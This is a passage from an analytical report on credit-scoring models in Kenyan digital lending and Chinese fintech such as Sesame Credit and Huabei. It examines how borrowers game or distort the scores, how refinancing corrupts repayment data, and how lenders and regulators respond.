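The Chinese company lost about 3.8 million yuan, or roughly $570,000, on its 5,214 random loans, but it could use them to train a better model. In the test on Weibo users, training on random loans instead of approved ones raised profit by about 50 yuan per approved loan when the model used all the data. The company would need to make about 76,000 loans at that gain to recover its losses. With conventional data only, the gain was about 94 yuan per loan, and 40,000 loans would be enough. These figures are rough because the test covered only 243 approved loans. They also assume that the gain lasts, but borrowers may change once the lender starts to use the new model.

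A lender can lose less money on random approvals by making fewer of them and lending smaller amounts, as the Kenyan lender did. It could also randomise only among applicants just below its cut-off, who are the least likely to default of those it would normally reject. That would show whether to move the cut-off slightly, but reveal little about applicants far below it.

The South African trial legally assigned interest rates at random, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues are too general when they say that regulation prevents lenders from doing this. The trial's design may have helped, since the lender only ever lowered people's rates. The lender lost interest, but no borrower paid more than usual.

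Random approvals can also harm borrowers. Most of the Chinese borrowers defaulted on their loans, many of which the company would otherwise have refused. The Kenyan lender reported defaulters to credit bureaus until April 2020, so someone it approved at random could end up with a worse credit record than if it had turned them down.

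## What surveys, interviews and loan records from Kenya show

Few lenders run trials like Tala's random approvals. Most evidence about digital borrowing in Kenya comes from what borrowers tell researchers, lenders' ordinary records and interviews with people who build scoring models. It points to several kinds of behaviour that could distort a model's predictions, especially borrowing from one lender to repay another.

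### How borrowers try to raise their limits

For *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019), the consulting firm MicroSave interviewed 50 people who had used digital credit. Most knew how to get a larger loan because lenders kept telling them in marketing messages. They borrowed often and repaid early. Some users of M-Shwari and KCB M-Pesa, two loans that banks offer through the phone company Safaricom, also saved more in their mobile accounts and made more mobile-money transactions.

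MicroSave calls all of this gaming, but some of it, such as saving more, may make people better borrowers. By contrast, one of the firm's borrower profiles describes a 47-year-old farmer who deposits savings from her *chama*, a local savings group, in her mobile wallet to raise her limit. Moving the money makes her look safer to the lender, but she hasn't saved any more, so she is about as risky as before.

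Business owners were most successful at raising their loan limits, while young people, casual labourers and the unemployed made slower progress. Lenders may have judged correctly that the owners were safer borrowers, or the owners may have found it easier to produce busy accounts. Interviews cannot show which explanation is right, or how common such tactics are.

Munyendo, Acar and Aviv, in *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, interviewed 20 users of loan apps in July 2021. Most did not know how the apps calculated their scores, although 17 of the 20 had a university degree. Most expected their score to depend on their borrowing and repayment history, and only a few suspected that the apps read their mobile-money messages. Users who know this little can hardly target particular phone indicators. Participants in the phone-data experiment likewise guessed secret rules badly. The rule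 users do know, to repay on time, is hard to fake unless they borrow the money from another lender.

### How many people borrow from several lenders

Putman, Mazer and Blackmon (2021), in *Report on the Competition Authority of Kenya Digital Credit Market Inquiry*, combined a phone survey with lenders' records. They dialled random numbers in September and October 2020 and surveyed 793 users of digital financial services, 430 of whom had taken a digital loan. The sample was younger, richer and more urban than Kenya as a whole. Among the borrowers, 77% said they had been unable to repay a loan at least once, and most had cut spending on food to repay one.

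The Competition Authority also asked lenders for records of every digital loan account from January 2019 to March 2020. Putman and colleagues could match borrowers across four lenders by phone number. MicroSave used credit bureau records of 19.1 million digital and conventional loans from 2016 to 2018.

| Evidence | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Putman and colleagues, survey | 430 digital borrowers | 33% had several digital loans open at once before March 2020 |
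| Putman and colleagues, loan records | Borrowers at four lenders | 6% had accounts with more than one of the four |
| MicroSave, bureau records | People with more than one digital loan | 26.4% took two consecutive loans within 30 days |

The 6% is a minimum because the four lenders did not include the two largest loan products or most of the app-based companies, and a borrower with two phone numbers counted as two people. Overlap varied greatly between lenders. At one small financial technology company, 65% of borrowers had also borrowed from at least one of the other three lenders, and such a company sees only a small part of its customers' debt.

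### Identity fraud or repeat borrowing?

MicroSave's summary calls the 26.4% "a definite indicator of identity fraud". MicroSave argues that a thief with stolen identity details can apply to several lenders within minutes, before any of them learns about the other loans. The summary also presents the figure as a share of all borrowers, but the detailed analysis counts only people with more than one digital loan. They made up 62% of digital borrowers, so the share of all digital borrowers is about 16%.

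The Competition Authority's records include a deposit-taking lender that the inquiry calls Provider F. Among customers who borrowed both from Provider F and from other lenders within 30 days of an earlier loan, 25.5% had ever defaulted on a loan from Provider F, compared with 36.2% of all its borrowers. This comparison makes frequent borrowers look more reliable than they are, because lenders often refuse further loans to people who have defaulted. But a thief would take loans almost simultaneously and repay none of them, so if most of these customers were thieves, far more of them would have defaulted.

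Two loans taken within 30 days need not overlap. Digital loans usually last about a month, but in the inquiry's records 37.5% of accounts took less than four weeks on average to repay. A shopkeeper who borrows to buy stock, repays after two weeks and borrows again would count towards the 26.4%. Lenders encourage this, and one borrower told MicroSave that a promotion offering free credit for same-day repayment was a reason to borrow more.

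Later in the report, MicroSave itself gives a plainer explanation, that loans are too small and too short, so people take another to cover their needs or repay the first. The Competition Authority's survey partly supports this. Among people with several loans at once, 52% cited emergencies and 35% said their limits were too small. Only 7% said they had borrowed to repay another mobile loan, and 4% some other loan. These answers probably understate refinancing. Someone who spends their wages on a repayment and then borrows to buy food may call the second loan an emergency, though in effect it repaid the first.

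The 26.4% therefore combines repeat borrowing, refinancing and some fraud. Every lender MicroSave interviewed considered identity fraud a threat, but the figure does not measure how common such fraud is.

### How refinancing corrupts repayment records

Suppose a person with no money to spare borrows 100 at 15% per loan. When the debt comes due, the borrower repays it with a loan from a second lender, and then does the same with a third and a fourth.

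| Lender | Amount lent | Amount due | What the lender records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 115 | Repaid in full |
| Second | 115 | 132 | Repaid in full |
| Third | 132 | 152 | Repaid in full |
| Fourth | 152 | 175 | Default |

The borrower could not have repaid any of these loans from income, but the first three lenders record a good customer and the fourth records a default. The first three earn 52 in interest between them. The fourth loses the 152 it lent, which equals the 100 the borrower originally spent plus that interest.

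When the first three lenders retrain their models, the models will associate this person's phone data with repayment. Those lenders may also raise the person's limit, which makes the next, larger refinancing possible. The fourth lender's model will associate much the same data with default. Even if the four records were pooled, a model would estimate a 25% chance of default for someone who cannot repay without new credit.

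A longer chain looks even safer, because with ten lenders only one loan in ten defaults, although the debt has grown to 405. The default rate per loan can therefore fall while borrowers go deeper into debt. As long as credit is easy to get, the models' favourable predictions keep coming true, which is a form of entrenchment. If many lenders cut back at once, the chains break and the same models suddenly fail.

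The Center for Financial Inclusion, a research organisation, argues that these models learn whether people are willing to repay, not whether they can afford to. In the data, someone who skips meals or borrows elsewhere to repay looks the same as someone who repays comfortably. Refinancing could explain the low default rate among Provider F's frequent borrowers, but so could the lender's refusal to lend again to defaulters. The inquiry did not trace whether borrowers used one loan to repay another, so it is unknown how much refinancing distorts Kenyan lenders' data.

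### Phone numbers that do not identify one person

Borrowers can hide a default by changing SIM cards. The bad record stays with the old number, and the borrower can apply again with a new number that has no history. A lender that retrains its model on such data may learn that people with short histories are risky, and so refuse genuine newcomers.

The evidence that Kenyan borrowers do this is thin. Mwesigwa and colleagues mention it in passing, relying on earlier work, and did not measure it in their own interviews. A second SIM may also have an innocent purpose. Putman and colleagues note that Equitel, a phone network linked to Equity Bank, had 2.8% of Kenyan mobile subscriptions in September 2020 but only 0.1% of text messages. This suggests many people keep an Equitel line for something other than everyday communication.

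Phone companies also reassign numbers that fall out of use. A manager with experience at a large phone company told Mwesigwa and colleagues that one number might have had six or seven owners, most of whom had taken digital loans. A new owner can inherit the previous owner's debt and even their listing as a defaulter. The lender's data then combine one person's phone use with another's repayment, which makes a model less accurate even if nobody tries to game it.

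### What shared credit records would change

When MicroSave published its report in 2019, only banks and microfinance institutions had to report loans to Kenya's credit bureaus. They reported monthly, which was too slow for loans that might last only a week. Some app lenders reported voluntarily, but in April 2020 the central bank barred non-bank digital lenders from the system. Putman and colleagues recommended that all digital lenders share records of both repayments and defaults, in real time or on the same day.

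In the refinancing example, the second lender would then see that the borrower already owed 115 and could refuse to lend. The first lender would record a default and lose 100, so its model would be trained on the borrower's real inability to repay. But if the lenders shared only past repayments, the fourth lender would see the first two loans repaid in full but not the 152 still owed on the third, and might offer even more. It would need the dates and amounts of every loan to notice that each new one arrived just as the last fell due and was 15% larger. The lenders would also need a reliable way to identify people, and Putman and colleagues suggest that national identity numbers would work better than phone numbers.

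Shared records can also spread mistakes. MicroSave found 191,765 digital loans listed as non-performing, meaning more than 90 days overdue, although nothing was owed on them. A listing lasted five years and cost $22 to clear, while about half of the people with non-performing digital loans owed less than $10. If every lender refuses listed people, a small or wrongly recorded default can stop them from showing that they would repay. Kenyan lenders were not this strict, since about 19% of the people with a non-performing digital loan in 2018 already had one from the previous two years.

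### How the people who build the models respond

Mwesigwa and colleagues interviewed 30 people between February and November 2025 and observed the work of four startups. Thirteen of the interviewees worked in AI and data, eight worked in financial services, and the rest were consultants, investors, development workers and policy specialists.

One startup, which the researchers call Moonshot, began with a simple model based on how much money had passed through a person's accounts in six months. Moonshot expected people with large flows to repay loans of 500 shillings (about $4), but only about 20% of borrowers did. A Moonshot employee explained that such customers hardly noticed small penalties. They often owed money to five or six lenders and chose whom to pay first. Repayment depended partly on a borrower's other lenders, which a model of the borrower's income could not capture.

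Moonshot then used surveys and focus groups to learn how borrowers think, and replaced yes-or-no decisions with individual credit limits. Of two people who seemed equally able to repay, the one who seemed less willing got a smaller loan. This limits the lender's loss, but it may also send the borrower to other lenders, since 35% of people with several loans in the Competition Authority's survey blamed small limits. At Provider F, each 100 shillings of accumulated late penalties was associated with a loan 116 shillings smaller and an annual interest rate 0.65 percentage points higher. A bad record may therefore encourage stacking, which makes later records misleading.

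The lenders also try to detect gaming. Moonshot treats a phone as suspicious if people have used it for 20 applications in ten days under four different numbers. Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that poorer Kenyans often share phones, so such rules can penalise ordinary habits. A data scientist at a large bank said that customers had learned to raise their limits by using their accounts more. The bank responded by capping the effect and basing 85% of the final score on credit bureau data. This reduces the incentive to fake account activity, but refinancing can still distort the bureau's repayment records.

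Startups get most of their new data from text messages. They reconstruct a person's finances from the alerts that banks and M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile-money service, send after each transaction. These alerts could help reveal loans from other lenders, but a model that adds up all incoming money could count those loans as income. Data scientists in Nairobi usually aimed for fewer than 20 indicators in a finished model, and a Moonshot employee dismissed claims of thousands as a "PR exercise". Borrowers may therefore find the models easier to work out than lenders' publicity suggests.

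One large bank updates its models of existing customers every month. If it waits until a loan is 90 days overdue before calling it a default, the outcome of a 30-day loan is not final until four months after the loan is made. Each monthly update must then rely on loans at least that old or on early signs of trouble. Moonshot updates its models less regularly and relies more on its assumptions about borrowers' psychology.

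### What default rates cannot say about a model

Neither surveys nor market-wide default rates can show whether a particular scoring model is accurate. Borrowers do not know what risk a lender assigned to them, and market-wide default rates reflect many models, loan terms and economic conditions. To test a model, researchers need its prediction for each borrower, saved before the loan, and the loan's outcome, and none of these Kenyan studies had both.

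Mwesigwa and colleagues take the 40% default rate for digital loans from the newspaper Business Daily. They also cite a 2025 Kenya Human Rights Commission report that puts the rate at 68.3% for the Hustler Fund, a government lending scheme launched in 2022. According to the phone company manager, the fund's model ignored betting and account turnover, which other lenders use, to reach more people. The fund also did not report defaulters to credit bureaus. Its high default rate could therefore reflect weaker screening of borrowers, weaker consequences for not paying, or both.

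Even a single lender's default figures depend on what it counts. At Provider F, the default rate was 7.2%, yet 36.2% of borrowers had defaulted at some point. The inquiry describes both as shares of borrowers, but they are compatible only if the 7.2% is a share of loans.

Mwesigwa and colleagues make a related mistake about the Gini coefficient, the accuracy measure that Kenyan lenders commonly use. The Gini equals twice the AUC minus 1, so like the AUC it depends only on how a model ranks applicants and cannot determine the default rate by itself. A product manager at a bank complained that models with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 still led to default rates of 15% to 30%. The researchers reply that such a Gini should give default rates of 3% to 6%, so the true Gini must have been much lower. But if 30% of applicants would default and a lender approves everyone, its default rate will be 30% even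 if its model ranks them perfectly.

Falling default rates are just as hard to interpret. MicroSave found that non-performing loans at banks linked to phone companies fell from about a quarter of loans in 2016 and 2017 to 6% in 2018, while the number of loans more than doubled. MicroSave suggests that better scoring may partly explain the improvement. But a 30-day loan issued in November 2018 could not be 90 days overdue until the following March. If the records stopped at the end of 2018, many of the newest loans had not had time to count as non-performing.

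## Sesame Credit and the people who tried to raise their scores

In January 2015 Ant Financial, a finance company affiliated with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, launched a credit score called Sesame Credit (Zhima Credit in Chinese) inside its payment app, Alipay. Users could look up their scores and watch them change, whereas Kenyan borrowers usually see a loan limit but not the score behind it. Ant did not publish the formula, so users had to guess what would raise their scores.

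### What the score measured and what it unlocked

Scores ranged from 350 to 950, and Ant updated them on the sixth of each month, according to Quartz's *I fixed my poor credit score by being a more loyal Alibaba consumer*. The app showed each user a pentagon diagram with five categories: personal identity, bills, credit card payments, social engagement and shopping habits. Yang (2018) reported in the Financial Times article *Does China's bet on big data for credit scoring work?* that the data came from hundreds of sources, including subway fares and purchases on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Partner companies gave Sesame some of their data on users, and in return Sesame helped them judge how likely each user was to break a contract.

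In *The Role of Digital Credit in Building Trust*, Fu, Chen and Sánchez-Ancochea studied the score with the company's cooperation. They explain that the score estimates a person's willingness to keep agreements, whereas conventional credit agencies look at income and assets. Someone who means well but has no money could therefore score highly. Paying and returning things on time raises the score, overdue payments lower it, and inactivity can lower it slightly.

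A high score let people rent bicycles, umbrellas, hotel rooms and flats without a deposit. Fu and colleagues surveyed 1,411 users in the winter of 2018–19, and the 151 who had rented a home this way saved an average of 1,554 yuan (about $220). One rental agency told the researchers that deposit-free homes made up about 20% of its listings but as much as 80% of its contracts.

Online lenders used the score too. Liu and Xu explain in *Sesame (Zhima) Score* that unregulated lenders could not use the national credit bureau, and their applicants often had no credit history. Sesame Credit's clients included Qudian, which described itself as China's largest online provider of small cash loans. According to Qudian's *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2017), its prospectus for American investors, it had 7.0 million active borrowers in the first half of 2017, and its cash loans averaged 920 yuan (about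 $136) for two months. Ant was one of its main shareholders, and most of its active borrowers came through Alipay.

Sesame gave Qudian credit analysis of applicants, and Qudian sent back its own analysis of borrowers, including how they repaid. This exchange could entrench the original scores, because only applicants whom Qudian approved could build a good record that went back to Sesame. By June 2017 Qudian had approved 17.6 million of its 47.9 million registered users. The strength of the loop would depend on how much weight each company gave the other's analysis.

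Qudian also reported that at most 0.5% of the money it lent in 2016 and early 2017 was more than 30 days overdue. But its active borrowers each took about six loans in half a year. If every defaulter had first repaid five loans of the same size, a 0.5% default rate on loans would mean that 3% of borrowers had defaulted.

Sesame is distinct from the government's social credit system, a set of state projects that record whether people and companies obey laws and court rulings, though people often confuse the two. Fu and colleagues point out that joining Sesame is mostly voluntary and that it mainly rewards people, whereas the state system also punishes them. The Swedish research institute ISDP found in *From Alipay to the Digital Yuan* (2023) that Sesame does not directly contribute user data to the national system. The company said in 2017 that it shared scores and data only with users' consent,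 according to Fintech Nexus' *Zhima (Sesame) Credit Responds to FT Article* (2017).

Sesame Credit is not completely separate from the state's social credit system. Yang reported that Sesame was one of several technology companies sharing data with the state planning agency responsible for that system. Sesame also received information from the state. *Credit Crunch* (Dawson, 2018), an article in the magazine The World of Chinese, describes a student whose score fell to the lowest level overnight after someone sued her over a debt and the court sent Sesame its list of defendants.

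### How users tried to raise their scores

Zheping Huang, a Quartz reporter, had a score of 588 when Sesame launched and 669 two years later, which Alipay rated as excellent. Over that time Huang had spent much more through the app, mostly on travel and restaurants, and had tried two of its new social features. Huang concluded that the increase reflected customer loyalty rather than trustworthiness as a borrower. But the score had improved in all five categories, including bills and credit card payments, and Sesame had two more years of records, so the extra spending may explain only part of the increase.

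Young migrant workers in Shenzhen, a manufacturing city in southern China, had a similar theory. Sixth Tone's *How Factory Workers Turn the Tables on China's Big Online Lenders* describes their methods, based on a researcher's interviews with them in 2017 and 2018. Jiwei, a 22-year-old factory worker, summed up the formula as "If you use it, it grows." He bought things online for his colleagues with his own credit, topped up his parents' phones and charged workplace expenses to his personal account. His borrowing limit rose, but when he spoke to the researcher, his score had not moved for three months, and he did not know why.

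Jiwei's purchases and repayments were real, but much of the spending was other people's, which made him look better off than he was. If his colleagues were slow to pay him back, he would be a riskier borrower than his record suggested. He also wanted a higher limit so that he could lend more of his salary to friends, who might help him later. In effect, Ant was lending to several people based on one person's record.

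Others looked for advice. Coda Story, an online magazine, found Chinese tutorials that promised easy ways to raise a score and articles on the traits of people who score above 750. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Berkeley, told Yang that users who discussed Sesame on social media almost always talked about how to improve their scores, and that loans were a big attraction.

Some people paid sellers to raise their scores. Dawson reports on a Beijing consultancy's investigation into sellers who offered to replace the personal details behind a score, such as education, job and property, for about 400 yuan ($60). One seller claimed to have earned 200,000 yuan with a partner in a month. In online forums, most customers said their scores had barely changed, and others saw a gradual rise. Huang's score also rose over time without such help, so these rises do not show that the service worked. Customers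 had to give the sellers their Alipay passwords, so they risked losing control of their accounts. Sesame told the investigators only that it verifies new information after users submit it.

### Why a visible score with a hidden formula invites guessing

Sesame Credit users saw one new score a month, based on hundreds of inputs. Almost anything they had done since the last update could seem to have caused a change in it.

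Suppose a trick has no effect, but most people's scores rise in two months out of three because their records are getting longer. If 300 people try the trick, about 200 will have a higher score the next month. Those 200 are more likely than the other 100 to recommend it online. To find out whether the trick works, users would have to change one habit at a time and compare themselves with similar people who had changed nothing.

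Some users will still guess parts of a hidden formula correctly. Participants in the Kenyan phone experiment were bad at guessing secret rules, but they had only a week with each one. Sesame users had years and could share what they learned. They could also guess the obvious parts, such as paying bills on time, and doing that might make them better borrowers. Hiding the formula probably slows gaming but doesn't prevent it.

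Wrong guesses can also benefit the company. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, describes games inside Alipay in which users win treasure boxes for buying subway tickets with the app, or feed a virtual chicken by using Alibaba's services. Players can donate some of their winnings to charity. Ant had not confirmed that playing or donating affected the score, but users speculated that it did. Someone who believes this has a reason to pay with Alipay instead of its rival WeChat, even if they are wrong. Publishing the formula would remove that reason, so the company has a commercial motive for secrecy as well as a technical one.

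### Did the score predict repayment?

Liu and Xu report that online lenders found the score useful. Yang, however, found that almost four years after the launch Ant had never used it for its own lending decisions. One Ant employee told Yang that "big data" was not always "strong data", meaning the most relevant information for predicting behaviour. Ant's decision does not settle whether the score was useful to other lenders, because Ant had the underlying records and little need for a summary of them.

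Critics doubted that a single number could serve so many purposes. Liu told Yang that resolving everything was "too big a burden" for one score. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that someone who evades taxes might always repay loans. Mark Natkin, a consultant in Beijing, thought the score mostly reflected how active people were on Alibaba's platforms.

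Wang, Chen and Da (2021), in *Zhima Credit Score in Default Prediction for Personal Loans*, used six standard methods to predict loan default with and without the Sesame score. All six did worse without it, but the one drop in AUC that the researchers highlight was small, from 0.942 to 0.937 for a decision-tree model. The lender's other data apparently contained most of the information in the score. The researchers also balanced their data by adding artificial examples of the rarer outcome, which can make every model look more accurate than it would be in practice.

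Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *数字足迹与违约预测* ("Digital Footprints and Default Prediction"), studied 46,607 people who borrowed from a licensed Chinese online lender in 2016 and 2017. They had each person's credit score from one large shopping platform and a list of their orders from another, but they do not name the platforms. The scores ranged from 164 to 605, which does not match Sesame's range, so the study is evidence about this kind of score, not about Sesame itself.

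| Information used to predict default | AUC |
|---|---|
| Bank cards held | 0.64 |
| Borrower's own statements (such as age and income) | 0.68 |
| Orders on the second platform | 0.69 |
| The first platform's credit score | 0.73 |
| Bank cards and own statements | 0.71 |
| Bank cards, own statements and credit score | 0.78 |
| All four | 0.81 |

The score was the best single predictor, and it added much to what the lender already knew. It also partly measured how much people shop, as its correlation with the number of orders a person had placed on the other platform in three years was 0.43. But the number of orders had almost no correlation with default (−0.02), compared with −0.13 for the score. Correlations with a rare event such as default tend to be small, but the difference between these two is large. Natkin's criticism may therefore be partly right for scores of this kind, which can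 reflect shopping that is irrelevant to repayment and still predict repayment well from other data.

The study covers one year of applications, so it cannot show whether the score lost accuracy as users learned how to raise it. The sample also leaves out anyone the lender refused. Hu and colleagues mention intermediaries who help weak borrowers embellish or forge the information that lenders check, but they consider long-run shopping records hard to manipulate.

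Ant's own lending decisions may also help predict whether people repay other lenders. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *消费行为在个人信用风险识别中的信息含量研究* ("The Information Content of Consumer Behaviour in Identifying Personal Credit Risk"), found that consumption data helped predict the repayment of cash loans beyond what credit records showed. According to Hu and colleagues, the study measured consumption by whether the borrower had a credit line from Huabei, Ant's equivalent of a credit card. Ant may have been good at picking reliable people. Its approval may also have helped cause the repayment it seemed to predict, because a borrower who can buy groceries on Huabei has more cash left to repay another lender.

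### Why paying more brings more credit

Jiwei's rule could be right about Huabei limits even if it was wrong about Sesame scores. Ouyang (2026), in *Cashless payment and financial inclusion*, tested whether paying through Alipay causes Ant to offer more credit. People who pay more through Alipay may also be richer, so Ouyang could not simply compare heavy and light users. The study instead used the spread of shared bicycles that people unlock by scanning a code with Alipay. Scanning a bicycle works like scanning to pay in a shop, so riders got used to paying this way. The bicycles reached cities at different times, and Ouyang compared changes in payments and credit lines across those cities, using records of 41,485 users from May 2017 to September 2020.

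Users' in-person payments rose by about 0.04% where 1% more bicycles appeared. Using these increases, Ouyang estimates that paying in person with Alipay in a given month raised the chance of having a Huabei credit line by 56.3%. For people who already had a line, a 1% increase in payments raised it by 0.41%. If that held for large changes, doubling payments would raise the median line of 3,400 yuan by about a third, to roughly 4,500. The gains were greatest for older and less educated people.

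These riders were not trying to impress a lender. Many were presumably moving payments from cash to Alipay, which does not change a person's income but lets Ant see more of it. This can make predictions more accurate, though it is neither gaming nor improvement. Ouyang finds less strategic behaviour among consumers than earlier research had found among firms, but the estimate also measures the reward for acting strategically. Ant may not be able to tell whether a person pays more through Alipay because of a bicycle or to get a bigger limit, as Jiwei did.

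The larger credit line then increases payments. Ouyang found that people spent more after getting credit and did not cut back later, though the share going to cigarettes, games and lotteries did not rise. Users made about a third of their in-person payments, by value, with the credit line. Payments and credit therefore raise each other, but they need not grow without limit. If a 1% larger line raised payments by 0.5%, for example, an initial 1% rise in payments would level off at about 1.26%.

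In June 2019, Huabei's delinquency rate was 1.16%, against 1.21% to 2.49% for the credit cards of listed Chinese banks, whose customers are usually safer. Ouyang suggests that Ant may have better data, but also that it can shut defaulters out of other services. People may repay because they need Alipay, so a low delinquency rate does not prove that the scoring is accurate.

### Loyalty and performative power

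Using Alipay creates the records that raise a Sesame score. A higher score lets people rent without a deposit within the Alipay network, and returning rented items on time raises the score again. People who pay in cash or through WeChat never build this record, even if they are just as reliable. Fu and colleagues call this an institutionalised bias, because scores depend on how much data people supply. Recent graduates, for example, may have scores too low for deposit-free housing, although young people are the service's main users. Rental companies could lower deposits or score thresholds for them. Without such exceptions, a low score caused by missing data can persist because it keeps people from using the services that would generate the data.

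Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a way to measure a firm's influence over its users. They define its performative power as

P = the maximum over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is user u's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm used the predictor f, and dist measures the difference between them. E is the expected value, used because the data can vary by chance. For Sesame, z(u) might be the share of a person's payments that goes through Alipay. If the most influential change that Ant could make to its score would raise this share from 50% to 58% for everyone, P would be 0.08. Because P is the maximum effect over all the changes Ant could make, the measured effect of any one change is a lower bound on P.

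A firm with power can profit by learning, which means fitting its model to people as they are, or by steering them towards behaviour that suits it. Hardt and colleagues prove that the error of a model fitted to existing data exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most 4LP, where L measures how strongly the error depends on the data and P is the firm's power. A firm with little power therefore gains little from steering. The distinction also applies to other goals, such as revenue, so Ant could profit from a score that keeps people using Alipay even if it predicts repayment poorly.

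In the paper's model, users will change their habits only if the trouble is no greater than the service's advantage over their next best option. If deposit-free rentals and other perks are worth 100 yuan a month to someone and a rival's perks are worth 80, that person will accept up to 20 yuan's worth of trouble a month to qualify. A monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power to change users' habits. When two firms offer identical services and compete for the same people, neither has any.

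In June 2020 Alipay had about 55% of the mobile payments market and its rival Tencent, the owner of WeChat, had about 40%, according to Ouyang. But the two companies' services differed. Hellobike's bicycles, for example, opened only with Alipay, which waived deposits for people with high scores. A user who switched would also have to build a new record elsewhere. The model therefore suggests that Ant had considerable power over its users despite the competition. Measuring that power would require comparing what users did before and after a change in the score, ideally with a group whose score stayed the same.

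Steering might also do some good. Zhao Xing, formerly Sesame's chief data scientist, told Yang that monitoring people gives them a reason to be more reliable. To promote this idea, Alibaba ran a trial in which people could borrow umbrellas and toys from unstaffed cabinets. Borrowers returned an average of 95% of the items, compared with the 62% of shoppers who had paid in two unstaffed shops four years earlier. TechNode objects that borrowing and shopping are different and that both trials were small. Other companies' umbrella schemes in Nanjing and Guangzhou also had return rates of 93% to 95%, while another start-up lost almost all of its 300,000 umbrellas.

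### The central bank's objections and what remains

In 2015 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, invited eight companies, including Sesame and Tencent's credit arm, to prepare for personal credit reporting. It gave them six months. More than two years later, none had a licence. In April 2017 Wan Cunzhi, who ran the bank's credit information bureau, explained why, as reported in Caixin Global's *Guinea-Pig Firms Slow to Help China Create Credit-Reporting System*:

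- Each company was building a closed loop around its own business, so it would not share credit data widely.
- Each belonged to a larger group, whose interests might conflict with fair ratings.
- The companies did not fully understand the rules on collecting credit information, so their reports might contain errors.

The closed loop affects accuracy because a score based on one company's data misses debts its customers owe elsewhere, much as Kenyan lenders miss loans made by their rivals. It also affects competition by giving people who want a good record a reason to stay with that company.

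The bank responded with a shared company, Baihang Credit Scoring, which began work on 23 May 2018 with a three-year licence, according to Xinhua's *China's first private credit scoring firm starts operation* (2018). An industry association owned 36% of it and the eight companies split the rest. Wan said that Baihang would take over the eight companies' personal credit rating work and that they could continue their other activities as data services, according to Caixin Global's *Launch of Unified Platform Boots Private Firms From Personal Credit Business* (2018). The data was hard to combine because the lenders that joined were very different and had no common standard. The central bank licensed a second company, Pudao Credit, in December 2020.

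These changes ended Sesame's business of rating people for lenders. Sesame had already lost many clients in the government's 2017 crackdown on high-interest cash loans. Qudian's dedicated Alipay channel also closed in 2018, but Qudian reported that its outstanding borrowers grew to 5.3 million by the end of that year. Ahmed told Yang that many people did not realise the score could no longer get them a loan. The score remained useful for renting without a deposit.

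Ant still bases its lending on the data it collects, but it uses its own models. By the end of 2025 its consumer finance company had served more than 400 million people, according to Caijing's *蚂蚁消金最新ESG报告* (2026), an article on the company's latest sustainability report. Huabei users can now request a higher limit, rather than only guess at what might raise it, by uploading any of more than 1,000 kinds of document, such as an electrician's or car mechanic's certificate. More than 6.6 million people have tried this feature, and limits have risen by an average of 1,477 yuan (about $200) per person.

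Ant reports that people whose credit limits it raised default less than its users overall. This does not show that certificates predict repayment, because Ant chose whom to approve and careful people may be more likely to apply. A higher limit may also give people a reason to repay. Users are less likely to misunderstand a request for certificates than a secret formula, but certificates bring back the problem of forgery, since the sellers Dawson describes were already offering fake degrees and property records.

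Ant has also gone from updating its lending strategies every 30 days to every 72 hours. Huabei gives customers up to 40 days to pay without interest, so Ant cannot know within three days whether people will repay what they borrowed under the latest strategy. It must rely on older loans or on early signs, such as what people buy. A lender that updates every three days may therefore be reacting mostly to changes in people's spending, which users like Jiwei had learned to adjust.

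## How borrowers reacted to Chinese peer-to-peer and cash lenders

Ant can block borrowers who default from using its payment app. Most other Chinese online lenders had no similar leverage, so some used phone data to pressure borrowers instead. This made some borrowers angry enough to stop paying. Others stopped because they expected the lender to collapse.

Chinese peer-to-peer (P2P) platforms matched borrowers with outside funders, mostly ordinary savers, and usually scored the borrowers. Cash lenders made small loans without collateral and without asking what the money was for. Some P2P platforms arranged such loans too.

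### From 2007 to closure in 2020

China's P2P market began in 2007, took off in 2013 and peaked at 2.8 trillion yuan (roughly $400 billion) of lending in 2017, according to *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?* (Huang, 2022). From 2013 to 2018, Chinese platforms lent more than those of all other countries combined. Counts of the platforms vary. Guo (2020), the head of the banking regulator, put the total over 14 years at more than 10,000 in *FinTech developments, challenges and supervision in China*, with over 5,000 open at once at the peak. The regulator had counted about 3,600 working platforms in November 2015.

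Fraud was common. Ezubao, which used new investors' money to pay earlier ones, collapsed in December 2015 owing 38 billion yuan to 895,000 people. Honest platforms also suffered. Li found in *Essays on the Economics of Peer-to-Peer Lending* that after the scandal Chinese platforms faced a higher risk of default and paid more to cover investors' losses, which pushed their returns below zero.

Cash loans grew quickly over the same years. Estimates of the market's size in late 2017 start at $14 billion, and the highest, from *Value of China's Payday Loan Industry Hits CNY1 Trillion* (Yin, 2017), is more than 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion). The estimates probably differ so much because cash loans had no official definition. The legal limit on interest was 36% a year, but many online lenders charged over 100%, according to Caixin's *China Issues New Rules to Clean Up Online Microloans* (2017).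 On 1 December 2017 regulators issued rules that required lenders to count fees towards the limit. The rules also banned loans to people without an income, violent debt collection and the illegal sale of customer data, and generally limited lenders to two extensions per loan.

Many platforms then failed in the summer of 2018. By October 2019 only 427 were still operating, and their outstanding loans had fallen to 590 billion yuan from 1.3 trillion in late 2017, according to Caixin's *Is China's Once-Booming P2P Sector Facing a Dead End?* (2019). The government later told the remaining platforms to close or become small-loan companies within two years. Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020) reported that none were left by mid-November 2020. Guo had said in August 2020 that platforms still owed investors more than 800 billion yuan. By February 2021 police had recovered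 80 billion, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

### What lenders took from the phone

*Angry Borrowers* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a leading Chinese cash lender decided on loans. Like other loan apps, the lender's app collected contacts, texts and call records. The lender also used applicants' identity details to look up criminal records, official penalties and phone bills. It approved applicants whose score passed a threshold.

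After approval, the lender encouraged borrowers to give it access to their social media, shopping and payment accounts, which could raise their limit. Among borrowers who later fell behind, 79% had given it access to their Taobao shopping account. The lender used all this information to sort people into six ratings, from A (the safest) to F.

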